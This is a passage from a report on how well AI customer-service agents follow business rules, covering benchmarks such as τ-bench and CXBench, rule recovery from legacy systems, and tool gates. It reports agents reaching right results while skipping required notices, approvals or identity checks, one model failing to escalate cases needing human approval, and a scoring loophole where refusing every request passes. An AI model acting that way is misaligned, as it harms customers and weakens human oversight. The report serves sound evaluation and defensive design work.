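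None of these companies reports running its old and new systems on the same cases. The retailer could send 5,000 past refund requests through both the workflow and the agent, with payments switched off, and count the broken rules and wrongful refusals from each. Airbnb already uses shadow runs, which test a check on live traffic without letting it block anything. One of these runs revealed a setting that would have blocked legitimate messages. Past requests can't test whole conversations, because a customer's second message depends on the reply to the first. For that, the retailer would need people or another model to play the customers.

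## Benchmarks: how well agents follow business rules given as text

Several benchmarks give an agent a company's rules as text and a set of tools, then score how it handles each request from customers played by a language model. In late 2026 the best agents complete between about 40% and 80% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Agents sometimes fail a task without breaking a rule, and they also break rules in tasks they appear to complete.

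### How τ-bench scores an agent

τ-bench ("tau-bench") comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop and a simulated airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders, which the agent can read and change only through its tools. The agent's prompt contains a policy document with rules such as a ban on exchanging orders that haven't arrived yet.

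GPT-4 plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single final state that the policy and the script allow. It also searches the agent's messages for facts she asked for, such as the $54.04 she gets back for the bottle. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

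This method catches violations of state rules but can miss violations of order rules. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can still pass if it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids.

Some of the tools enforce simple conditions and return an error if, for example, the agent names a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Others are more permissive, such as the airline's booking tool, which accepts any number of paid bags although the policy sets the free allowance by membership level and cabin.

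A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have their own tools, such as one for switching off airplane mode. Agents scored about 20 percentage points lower when they had to talk a customer through the steps than when they controlled everything themselves. Some failures on these benchmarks therefore come from poor communication and don't involve a business rule.

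### How a good average can hide unreliable tasks

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails any task now and then. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and compute

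pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. Simply raising c/n to the power k would give too high a figure on average.

Suppose the retailer tests two agents on ten kinds of refund request, with ten attempts at each. Agent A handles nine kinds correctly every time and always fails the tenth. Agent B gets nine out of ten attempts right on every kind. Both average 90%, but for k = 5, agent A scores 0.9 and agent B scores C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 126/252, or 0.5. The retailer can send the tenth kind of request to staff and use agent A for the rest, but it can't do the same with agent B, which could fail on any request.

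In 2024, the best model tested, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. More recent results show the same kind of gap. In 2026, GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 on CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants (0.68 against 0.67), but a lower pass^3 (0.53 against 0.58). *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from Princeton's HAL leaderboard, lists two agents with similar accuracies, 83.1% and 80.8%, but scores of 0.77 and 0.65 for ending repeated runs the same way. Sierra also found that some models with lower overall scores were much more consistent.

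pass^k treats all failures alike. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund and an agent that pays an impostor both fail the task, so a company that cares about R1 still has to read the failed runs.

### Scores in late 2026

The newest airline scores come from the *τ²-Bench* page of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In its snapshot of December 3, 2026, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0%. Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, a copy of the table, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. More than two dozen entries score between 76% and 80%, and a model's score often varies by about two points between runs, so the order at the top is weak evidence of which model is better.

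Agents score lower on two other benchmarks. In τ³-bench's banking tasks, the agent must find the relevant rules in a collection of about 700 documents. The best model scores just above 50%, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company also runs AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office workflows from the automation company Zapier. Its tasks include guardrails that represent business rules.

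| Benchmark | What counts as success | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | Correct final database and required facts | GPT-5.1 80.0%, Qwen3.5 397B 79.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 79.2% |
| τ³-bench, banking | Correct account changes, with rules found by search | Qwen3.8 Max 51.3%, Grok 4.6 50.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 50.5% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Every objective met and no guardrail broken | GPT-6 Astra 41.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 32.1%, Claude Opus 5 28.3% |

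In the other 58.4% of AutomationBench-AA workflows, GPT-6 Astra may have left some objectives unfinished without breaking a rule. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that every model tested at the benchmark's July launch broke some guardrails. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, with one violation for every 15 objectives it completed.

### Right result, wrong procedure

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores results and procedure separately. It has 120 customer service tasks, 20 for each of six regulated sectors, and 53 requirements drawn from published regulations and the procedures companies use to apply them. For example, if a bank requires customers who report an error by phone to confirm it in writing, US rules oblige the bank to tell them so during the call and give the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without doing this, and the final record will look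 the same as if it had.

Code checks the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model judges the wording of the conversation against a checklist. A run passes on procedure only if it meets every requirement that applies. Seven models produced 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.3%) reached the right result, but only 116 (13.8%) also followed the procedure, so four out of five runs that reached the right result broke at least one requirement.

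| Sector | Right result | Right result and right procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

The breaches vary in seriousness. One insurance rule requires the agent to read the policy summary before it checks whether the caller may report the claim. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 runs that had the right result but the wrong procedure, and doing so may harm nobody. In another insurance run, the agent had a damaged car reviewed as a total loss without ever checking the caller's authority, which could be serious.

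Most of the evidence for these breaches comes from the judging model, which alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs. A software engineer reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The judge passed 33 and the engineer 27, so the judge doesn't seem too strict. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge, and their reviewers were not lawyers.

These low scores came from a system that already had a gate. In the main experiment, the agent could only draft a request, and the software submitted it after the customer confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 was allowed to submit requests itself, the share of fully correct runs fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Leaving out the checks on submission itself, the share without the gate was 18.3%. The gate guaranteed confirmation before submission but had little effect on whether the agent gave notices or made the other checks.

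### Finding the rule that applies

The retailer's agent has its five rules in the prompt, but an agent in a large company may first have to find out which rule applies. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 tasks based on the workflows of a payments company. The agent can search 789 documents and use 601 business tools. Some documents are out of date, and others cover a similar product or another region. The newest rule isn't always the right one, since an expired insurance policy may still cover an accident that happened while it was in force.

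Code checks whether the agent reached the customer's goal, whether it followed the rules along the way, and whether it left protected records alone. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays a $60 bill from it, and a later refund restores the balance. Checking only the final balance would miss the breach, but the benchmark catches it by checking each change.

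Claude Opus 5 met all the conditions in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three of its attempts on 40.0% of tasks, well above the 23% expected if every attempt had the same 61.3% chance of success. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, as the coding agents' were.

These two models mostly failed by not reaching the goal. GPT-6 Sol reached it in 97 of 150 runs and met the other conditions in 92 of those. About 5% of its apparently successful runs therefore contained a breach, compared with 80% in CXBench. Both the models and the rules differ between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues check approvals, balances and protected records, which resemble R2 and R3, while many of CXBench's requirements concern what the agent has to tell the customer. The evidence that agents fail to tell customers what they should is stronger than the evidence that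 the best agents pay out money they shouldn't.

Weaker models broke more rules. The small Qwen3.5-9B failed the process checks in 122 of 150 runs, and in 88 of its runs it tried to carry out an operation before anyone had approved it. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the goal but broke a rule, it most often did so by letting a cash reserve fall below its minimum.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened about 20 documents per run, although the reference solutions needed about five. Giving it the right documents raised its success rate only from 43.3% to 50.0%. When the researchers instead put everything the customer knew into the opening message, the rate rose to 70.0%. For this model, getting the facts from the customer and remembering them was a bigger obstacle than finding the rule. A gate for R3 would not fix this, because it can't detect that the agent forgot to ask which card the customer wants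 the money on.

### A risk that the model noticed but did not escalate

*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) studied a single decision in the onboarding of new staff. A model read each new employee's profile and chose standard handling, enhanced handling or mandatory human approval. Company policy required approval for anyone with high data access who was a manager or contractor. A contact-centre company had invented the 166 profiles to resemble its real ones, and 43 of them required approval under this policy.

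Qwen2.5, a small model that the researchers ran on a laptop-class chip, assigned all 43 to enhanced handling. It treated them as higher risk but didn't send any of them for the required approval. Qwen2.5's accuracy on whether a case needed approval was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles didn't need it. Llama 3.1, another small model, sent all 43 for approval, along with ten people who didn't need it.

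The researchers then added a fixed minimum. Code calculates the least strict route that policy allows for each profile, and the system takes that route or the model's choice, whichever is stricter. With the minimum in place, all 43 cases went to a person, whatever the model proposed. The system using Qwen2.5 chose the same route in all three runs for 100% of profiles, up from 73%. The minimum can't make a route less strict, so Llama 3.1 still sent eight people for approval unnecessarily.

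This study provides little evidence of how well models follow written rules, because Pacella and colleagues left the policy out of the prompt and Qwen2.5 had to guess the company's cutoff. A current frontier model given the policy would probably do far better. The study is better evidence for the fixed minimum, whose effect doesn't depend on the model. A rule like R3 suits this design well because code can require approval above $500, and the agent can still ask for it on a $200 refund that looks suspicious.

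### Compliance as instructions accumulate

τ-bench, CXBench and BizAgentBench can't test Krishnaprasad's figure of eight instructions, because none of them adds rules one by one while keeping the tasks the same. The closest experiment is an old one in which Yao and colleagues removed the whole policy document. GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but on the shop tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The shop's rules were close to common sense, so the model mostly kept to them without reading them. A good score on such tasks is weak evidence that the model will follow an arbitrary rule. The retailer's R1 is what most people would expect of a shop, but nobody could guess the $500 in R3.

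In the 2024 study, success fell as requests required more database changes. In 19% of the failures that the researchers examined, GPT-4o completed only part of the request, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it changed on all of them. Another 25% were wrong decisions, often because the agent had overlooked a rule, and 55% involved wrong details in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. This evidence doesn't show how compliance changes as the number of rules grows from five to fifty.

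### Do stronger models close the gap?

Stronger models break fewer rules. In CXBench, GPT-4o mini reached the right result almost as often as the much newer GPT-5.4 (62.5% against 64.2%), but it both reached the right result and followed the procedure in only 2.5% of runs, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.4. In BizAgentBench, the share of runs with a breach ranges from 83.3% for Qwen3.5-9B to 4.0% for Claude Opus 5. Earlier in 2026, Sierra put the remaining room for improvement on the banking tasks at about 63 points, which implies a best score near 37%. By December the best score was 51.3%. CXBench has not tested the strongest agents of late 2026, so its 13.8% figure may already understate their performance.

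Progress in following one set of rules may not carry over to another. Qwen3.5 397B ranks second on the airline table with 79.5%, but it met all of BizAgentBench's conditions in only one of 150 runs. The retailer can't infer from a public score how well an agent will follow its own five rules.

These benchmarks are also too small to establish the reliability that R1 requires. Claude Opus 5 committed a breach in two of 50 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Even 50 runs without a breach would be compatible with a rate of up to 6%, by the rule of three.

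### Simulated customers and wrong answer keys

Some failures come from the simulated customer rather than the agent. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made mistakes in 40% of the shop conversations and critical mistakes in 12%. In the phone company conversations, where the software limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. OpenRouter warns that its simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early or reveals its hidden script. Switching the model that plays the customer also changes the scores, though only modestly in BizAgentBench, where one agent scored between 30.7% and 36.0% with four different simulators.

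These customers also follow scripts. Some ask for things the policy forbids, but they don't search for wording that works, as a fraudster would.

The answer keys have faults too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answers and contradictions in the policy. An agent that follows the policy correctly can fail such a task. Sierra's τ³-bench, which Barres announced in March 2026, includes corrections from outside contributors. Scores from 2024, such as GPT-4o's 35% on the airline tasks, are therefore hard to compare with today's 80%.

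Other scoring faults help the agent. When the right response is to refuse a request, an agent passes as long as it changes nothing, so one that refuses every customer would pass all such tasks. OpenRouter shows GPT-4o mini passing one of these tasks by citing the correct rule, then failing it in another run by cancelling the booking and promising a $208 refund. Exact matching can be too strict. An agent that reports savings of $23,552.50 fails if the expected answer is "23553".

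### No workflow engine to compare with

None of the customer service benchmarks runs a workflow engine on the same tasks. A bank's online dispute form could print the notice about written confirmation on every page and so meet that requirement every time, but it would be useless to a customer who can't tell which of three charges is wrong. Without a score for the form, CXBench's 5.7% for banking shows how far the agents fell short of the rules, but not whether the bank would have been better off keeping its old system.

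Pacella and colleagues did include a version with coded rules, and it made the right decision for all 166 profiles. This was certain in advance because the code and the correct answers came from the same policy. The profiles were also already in structured fields, so the code never had to interpret a letter. The result suggests that the company did not need a model for that particular decision.

If the retailer ran its workflow and its agent on the same past requests, it would also have to count the cases each system hands to staff, because the workflow would probably hand over more. Most current benchmarks don't count these cases separately. If an agent passes a difficult refund to a clerk when it could have paid it, these benchmarks score the task as a failure.

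## Studies of recovering business rules from old systems

The benchmarks start from a written policy, but the retailer has no complete list of its rules. Its manual covers R1 and R3, its database enforces R2 and R4, and no document mentions the cap on its refund form. The retailer has to find these rules before it can put them in a gate. Studies of rule recovery suggest that language models find most rules that are stated in one place in a text or program, and do worse with rules that depend on several places.

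### Where to look

| Source | What it can show | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration | Exact thresholds, calculations and branches, including forgotten ones | The reason for a rule, and whether anyone still wants it |
| Database constraints | State rules such as R2 and R4, whichever program writes the data | Order rules, and rules about data held elsewhere |
| Access rights | Who can submit, approve or pay, which is part of R3 | Whether the company granted each right on purpose |
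| Event logs | What happened, in what order and how often | Cases that never came up, and attempts that a form prevented |
| Written policy | The intended rule, sometimes with its reason | Later changes, and rules that engineers added |
| Staff | Exceptions, workarounds and steps outside the software | Rules that the software applies without their noticing |

Most of these sources contain part of R3. The $500 figure is in the decision table, access rights keep clerks from approving, the manual requires a second person, and only the staff know that a travelling manager sometimes approves by phone. If the manual gives $500 and the decision table gives $5,000, the retailer at least knows which rule to ask about.

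Some rules only appear when someone combines records from different departments. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example from AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid programme. AHCCCS pays for three definitive drug tests in 90 days if a patient's last positive result was more than 90 days ago, but only one every seven days after a recent positive. In the example, a patient has a definitive test on March 23 and a positive result from a cheaper screening test on March 26, and the clinic orders another definitive test that day. The new positive result has changed the limit to one test every seven days, so the programme won't pay for the second definitive test, even though the billing records alone suggest that it will.

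### Extraction from code

In a telecom project that Ahmed and Galib recall, a translated program compiled without errors but no longer contained an exemption for suspended accounts that had been in use for fifteen years. To avoid such losses, Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, had models list the old rules before writing any new code. Four agents work in turn:

1. An analyser reads the old code, configuration, database structure and any documents, and compiles a rule inventory. Each entry has a plain description, a location in the source, the inputs and effects, and a confidence level. The analyser also marks whether the code states the rule openly or only implies it, for example through a default value.
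2. A second agent arranges the rules in a graph. Each node is an operation with conditions that must hold before and after it, and each arrow shows a sequence, a condition, parallel work or an error path. The graph also lists invariants for the whole process.
3. A generator writes the new program from the graph.
4. A validator tests the program against the graph and sends failures back to the generator, up to three times.

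For the retailer, the node "pay refund" would have the condition "customer has passed the identity check", so R1 would be a line that a reviewer can read.

Ahmed and Galib tested the system on eight synthetic scenarios, seven from telecoms and one from banking, each with about 200 to 300 lines of old-style code. The reference lists for these scenarios contained 106 rules, 42 of which the code implied but did not state. The main measure, behavioural equivalence, is the share of tests that the new program passes, with one test per rule. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the system averaged 23.0%. A single prompt with all the old material scored 12.4%, and a single prompt that asked the model to reason step by step scored 4.5%.

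The validator's feedback did not help on average, since the system scored 23.8% without it. Feedback raised the score for contract renewals from 0% to 53.3% but cut the score for billing disputes from 75.8% to 12.1%, because repairs to two rules broke seven others.

The agents extracted rules far better than they implemented them. On average, the graph contained 92.3% of a scenario's reference rules, so most of the losses came later, when the model wrote the new program. This is encouraging for a retailer that wants only a list of its rules, not a new refund system. However, the 92.3% may be too high. GPT-4o drafted the reference lists and one person edited them, so a rule that both models overlooked would not count as missing.

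Stronger models reversed the result. With GPT-4o, the single prompt scored 19.6% and the four agents 15.3%. With GPT-5.3-codex, a later coding model, the scores were 16.0% and 7.8%. Ahmed and Galib argue that stronger models write better first drafts, which the feedback then damages. With eight scenarios and three trials each, chance could also account for differences of this size. Some programs scored zero because they didn't run, so their scores don't show whether their rules were correct.

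A study of a working system gives better evidence about recent agents. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) describes using Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model to move 12 features of a shopping mall management program to a modern language. The engineer who maintains the old program had manually listed 331 business rules and database operations in these features. The agent reproduced 70% of them overall, including 92% of those in simple features, 81% in medium ones and 47% in complex ones.

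Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions, although the agent had access to all the relevant code. The other six were faulty implementations. One omission resembles the loss of R3. When a purchase request needed higher approval, the old program emailed the approvers and kept the request pending until they acted on it. The new version saves every request as open and never contacts the approvers. Users would see no error, because the program no longer has an approval step that could fail.

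How well the agent recovered rules depended more on where the old program kept them than on the size of the feature. The agent reproduced 92% of the rules in a price negotiation feature of more than 4,000 lines, where the rules were together in well-organised classes. It reproduced only 67% in a brand list of under 1,000 lines, where the program had a rule in the code behind a screen. The retailer's cap on refunds is in similar code. The agent also missed rules that depended on settings loaded from the database at startup.

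Alves and colleagues gave the agent one attempt at each feature and no feedback. The 12 attempts cost about $50 in total, so a second pass that looks only for missing rules would be cheap, though the study did not try one. They asked the agent for a new program, not a list of rules. Given the gap Ahmed and Galib found between these two tasks, the same agent might have done better at listing the rules.

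The largest project covers 3.4 million lines of COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, at a financial company. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (2026) describes a tool that uses ordinary software to map the calls and data flows, then a language model to write the rules from this map. Experts agreed with 93% of the rules they sampled. That figure mainly measures whether the extracted rules were correct, and the tool was known to miss some rules. Analysts working by hand made 5,492 errors on the whole collection, so an expert's list is not a perfect standard either. The tool made 5,950 errors, about 8% more, in less than a third of the time.

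Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, looked for ways to spot bad summaries of COBOL when no expert has written a correct one. They describe a sample of 100 pieces of code, but their results add up to 30. A model that compared each summary with its code flagged omissions in eight summaries, which experts confirmed. The omissions involved error handling, branches for unusual cases and validation rules, the parts of a program most likely to contain a business rule that nobody remembers. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries the method rated highest. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

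Some of a program's behaviour comes from the programming language and appears nowhere in the program's text. *SEDCoT* (2026) mentions COBOL's decimal arithmetic and the starting values it gives variables by default. Suppose the retailer refunds a $20 order in three equal parts. A program that drops fractions of a cent pays $6.66 three times, or $19.98. A replacement that rounds to the nearest cent pays $6.67 three times, or $20.01, and breaks R2.

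### Extraction from written policy and from staff

*Business as Rulesual* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of recovering rules from written policy. It uses 409 business documents, most of them real, in which experts marked 2,855 rules. Each rule has an action and a condition, and each condition consists of a subject, a comparison and a value. R3 fits this format well: if the refund amount (subject) is above (comparison) $500 (value), get approval (action).

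Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses rules or adds false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at marking the parts of each rule, averaging 0.905. The models were worse at working out how the rules depend on each other, such as which must come first and which apply only on one branch. Gemini 2.5 Pro led again with 0.764, and GPT-5 scored 0.589. A model may therefore find the $500 in a policy manual but put the approval at the wrong step. The benchmark's format also leaves out exceptions and time limits, so the results don't show how well models would extract R5.

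Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, focused on rules about the order of steps. They used Declare, a language of fixed templates. In Declare, R1 becomes Precedence(verify identity, pay refund), which allows a refund only after an identity check. R5 becomes Response(close case, send notice), which requires a notice at some point after the case is closed but leaves out R5's deadline.

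One study tested models on 31 rules, each worded in three ways. When given examples and one sentence at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found 98% of the rules, but only about three quarters of the rules they returned were correct. When given whole paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 95% of the rules, and 89% of those it returned were correct. The better models added false rules more often than they missed real ones, and a false rule in a refund gate blocks legitimate refunds.

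Another twelve sentences were deliberately unclear. One said that "an objection" could occur only once, although the process had two kinds of objection. In nearly every case, o3 asked a relevant question or returned no rule. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek Chat usually chose an interpretation and wrote a rule. R3 is similarly unclear about two $300 refunds on one order, and a model that guesses would choose one interpretation without telling the retailer that there was a choice.

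Norouzifar and colleagues also worked with an expert at UWV, the Dutch agency that runs unemployment and disability benefits. The expert described the claims process from memory and included a step that doesn't exist, the unblocking of ineligible claims. The step wasn't in the list of logged activities given to the model, so the model could generate a question about it, and the expert withdrew it. Other rules came up only when the expert looked at a flowchart an algorithm had drawn from the log. The chart allowed repeated repayments and one kind of block on rejected claims, and the expert objected to both. This evidence comes from one person and one process, but it suggests that the retailer should show its clerks a draft to correct as well as asking them what the rules are.

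Sterling's method requires more work from the expert at the start, who writes an *ontology*, a formal description of the things, processes and roles in a field. A language model then derives at least one invariant from each policy rule in the ontology and from each condition that must hold before a process can occur. To find gaps, a person follows a case from beginning to end and checks at every step whether the invariants block all the moves that should be impossible. If a refund case could go straight from "order found" to "refund paid", R1 is missing from the list. Sterling reports using ontologies to derive agents in seven fields, but gives no measurement of how many rules the method recovers or misses.

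### Mining logs and execution traces

Process mining reconstructs a process from its event log, in which every entry has a case number, an activity and usually a time. A typical algorithm counts how often each activity directly follows another and builds a flowchart from the counts. Other tools test a proposed rule against the log.

Norouzifar and colleagues use two measures for such tests. *Support* is the share of all cases in which the rule applied and held. *Confidence* is the share of applicable cases in which the rule held. Suppose 8,000 of the retailer's 10,000 cases include a refund, and an identity check came before the refund in 7,990 of them. R1 then has a support of 79.9% and a confidence of about 99.9%. The ten exceptions may be violations, refunds at a shop counter where the customer showed a card, or refunds where nobody recorded a check made by phone.

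Daikon, a research tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed around 2000, applies a similar idea to the variables inside a program. It records their values at chosen points while the program runs, tests many possible relations between them, and discards any that a run contradicts. On the retailer's refund function, the remaining relations might include "total refunded is at most the amount paid", which is R2. They might also include "amount is at most 480", if no run used a larger amount. Daikon's developers call its results "likely invariants" for this reason.

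A log with no violations of R3 does not prove that the software enforced the rule, because other causes can produce the same log. Suppose 60 of the 8,000 refunds were above $500, and someone other than the requester approved each of those 60. The software may have refused any large refund without that approval. Or it may have been able to pay without approval, but the clerks always asked because their supervisor had taught them to. Or perhaps an approver was always nearby when a large request arrived, so nobody was tempted to skip the step.

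More data would not show whether the system would have allowed a large refund without approval, because the data only record what people did. By the rule of three, 60 approvals out of 60 put the rate of unapproved large refunds below about 5%, and 6,000 out of 6,000 would put it below 0.05%.

If the retailer sold nothing above $500 that year, the log contains no violations of R3 either, so a tool that only counts violations would rate the rule as perfect. Under Norouzifar and colleagues' definitions, the rule has a support and a confidence of zero, so the analyst can see that it was never applied.

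The details of R3 are just as uncertain. If the largest refund without approval was $470 and the smallest with approval was $515, any threshold between them fits the log. If all the approvers happened to be managers, a stricter rule that only managers may approve also fits. The workflows that Malik's system at Microsoft derives from agent runs have the same limits.

An engineer can test whether the software or the clerks enforced the approval rule, which the log can't show, by entering a $501 refund without approval in a test copy of the old system. If the system refuses the refund, the rule is in the software; otherwise, the clerks were enforcing it. The retailer should find this out before it replaces the clerks, because an agent that uses the old functions keeps the software's checks but not the clerks' habits.

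### Turning policy prose into formal rules

A gate or policy engine needs R3 as a formula. Automated Reasoning checks, a service on Amazon's language model platform Bedrock, translates policy text into formulas. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the approach behind it. A language model writes the formulas, each with a plain-language version. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then reasons with them.

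The solver's logic is exact, but it works only on the formulas it receives. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a translation changes "greater than" to "less than", and the solver reports that each version can be true. If R3 were mistranslated as "refunds below $500 need approval", a check for contradictions would not catch the error.

A translation can allow too much, as R3 would if it lost the words "other than the requester", or too little, for example by accepting approvals only from managers. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that no program can check for either fault, because only the user knows what the text was supposed to mean.

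Software can still help the user notice a fault. The system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates the same requirement for a medical device several times and treats differences between the translations as a sign of ambiguity. For R3, one translation might add up the refunds on an order and another might treat each separately. A solver can then find a case where the two translations give different results, such as two refunds of $300. The retailer's refund manager can decide which result is right without reading a formula.

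*NeuroSTAR* (2026) similarly compares several candidate translations of order rules. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of examples. The researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies, so the high scores apply to unusually clear sentences. On real driving laws, the main difficulty was matching the words of the law to a fixed vocabulary of events and conditions. The retailer has the same problem with "refund", which may or may not include a goodwill voucher.

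Clearer wording helps even if the rule stays in a prompt. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking contracts against company policy, a model's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4% when it received both the vague policy and a version that stated the conditions explicitly.

### Checking the recovered rules

Tracing each rule to its source catches rules the model made up. The COBOL tool links every rule to the lines of code that support it, and checks that the programs and data fields named in the rule exist. The links can also help find omissions, because a branch in the old code that no rule refers to may be one the model missed. But a correct link doesn't prove that the model described the code correctly.

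Replaying cases through the old and new systems tests behaviour directly. Alves and colleagues ran both versions of each feature under the same scenario and compared the resulting databases record by record. In a feature for mobile devices, the old program updated an existing record but the new one added a duplicate each time. A payment function with that fault would break R4.

Past cases don't test prohibitions well, because the old system prevented most of the forbidden actions. Few of the retailer's 8,000 refunds will include someone trying to approve their own request. The retailer has to add test cases for this by hand, along with cases for a $501 refund that nobody approved and a request that arrives twice.

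*Mutation testing* shows whether any test would fail if a rule were lost. An engineer breaks the rule in a test copy of the system, for instance by changing "above $500" to "above $600", and runs all the tests again. If they still pass, they don't protect the threshold. Tests with refunds of $100 and $900 would still pass after this change, but a test with a refund between the two thresholds, such as $550, would fail.

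The method can also expose a check that exists but never runs. In the shopping mall program, the agent rewrote the rule that no two devices may share an identification number, but neither the function that creates devices nor the one that updates them called the check. A second engineer, reviewing the result independently, counted the rule as preserved. Deleting the check would have revealed the fault, because no test result would have changed.

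A solver can search the finished list for conflicts. Suppose the retailer's manual promises every refund on the day of the request, approvers work only on weekdays, and R3 applies. The solver would find that a $600 request made on a Saturday can't satisfy all three. In the medical device study, counterexamples like this were the most useful signal for repairs.

The process owner, the manager responsible for refunds, then has to review the list. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* requires human review and calls recovered rules "review candidates, not approved policies", because old code may contain outdated or unfair rules.

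### Deciding whether an old behaviour is a requirement or a bug

In Ahmed and Galib's order validation scenario, the program blocks orders from suspended accounts but allows orders to disconnect the service. This exemption looks like a mistake unless the reader considers that a suspended customer may want to leave. The brand list in the shopping mall program showed only records with a number above zero. This condition kept invalid records off the screen, though it could be mistaken for a leftover from an old repair.

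Other oddities are mistakes, and replay can't distinguish them from intended rules because it treats the old system as correct. If the retailer's decision table has 5000 where someone meant 500, an agent that asks for approval of a $700 refund will fail the comparison. The manual suggests a typing error, but a manager may have raised the threshold years ago without anyone updating the manual. The table's change history, the recollections of the people who changed it and the way clerks handle a $700 refund today may show which explanation is right.

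A system can behave the same way consistently for years without that behaviour being a requirement. For example, Robodebt's averaging formula was unlawful, but it would have had a confidence close to 100% in the scheme's own log.

Sometimes nobody can find out what an old rule was for. If the rule only delays a payment, the retailer can keep it for now and send the blocked cases to staff, because a late refund is easier to fix than a payment to the wrong person. If the rule takes money from customers, as an unexplained restocking fee does, the retailer should suspend it for now.

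## Experiments with typed tools and checks before each action

Once the retailer has a reviewed list of rules, it has to put each one where the agent can't bypass it. The most direct place is the refund function. If the retailer can't change that function, it can put a gate in front of it. In experiments, gates reliably stopped the calls they were written to stop. Their effect on the number of requests the agent completed ranged from a clear increase to a slight decrease.

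### Rules in a tool's interface

Developers describe a tool to the model through its name, description and arguments, and careful design of these prevents some mistakes before any check runs. OpenAI advises developers to choose arguments that cannot express an invalid state. It gives the example of a light switch with separate `on` and `off` fields, which is a poor design because a model could set both to true. A refund tool with separate fields for refunding to a card and refunding as store credit has the same fault, which can be avoided by using a single field that accepts one of the two values.

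Leaving an argument out is even safer. If refunds always go back to the original card, the tool needs no account field, and a fraudster can't persuade the model to fill one in. The server can also look up facts that the model never receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that whether an action is allowed often depends on facts from identity systems, permission records and earlier interactions. If last month's refund isn't in the model's input, the model can't apply R2 correctly, however well it reasons.

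| Feature | In the retailer's refund tool | Rules it helps to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted argument types | The amount is a whole number of cents, and the reason is one of four codes | None by itself |
| Values from the server | The order, requester and request identifier come from the case | R2, R3, R4 |
| Preconditions | The function refuses to pay unless the verification service has recorded a check | R1, R2, R3 |
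| Unique request keys | A repeated key returns the first result | R4 |
| Narrow permissions | The agent's account can request refunds but can't approve them or write to the payments table | R3, and it closes routes around the other rules |
| Tools offered only in certain states | The refund tool appears after verification | R1 |

R5 is missing because no feature of a refund tool makes an agent send a notice.

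Offering a tool only in certain states may not prevent repeated calls. OpenAI's interface lets an application restrict the tools for each request to the model, but the model may return several calls at once. If it returns two refund calls, removing the tool after the first is too late to stop the second. Developers can turn off simultaneous calls, but a check inside the function works with either setting.

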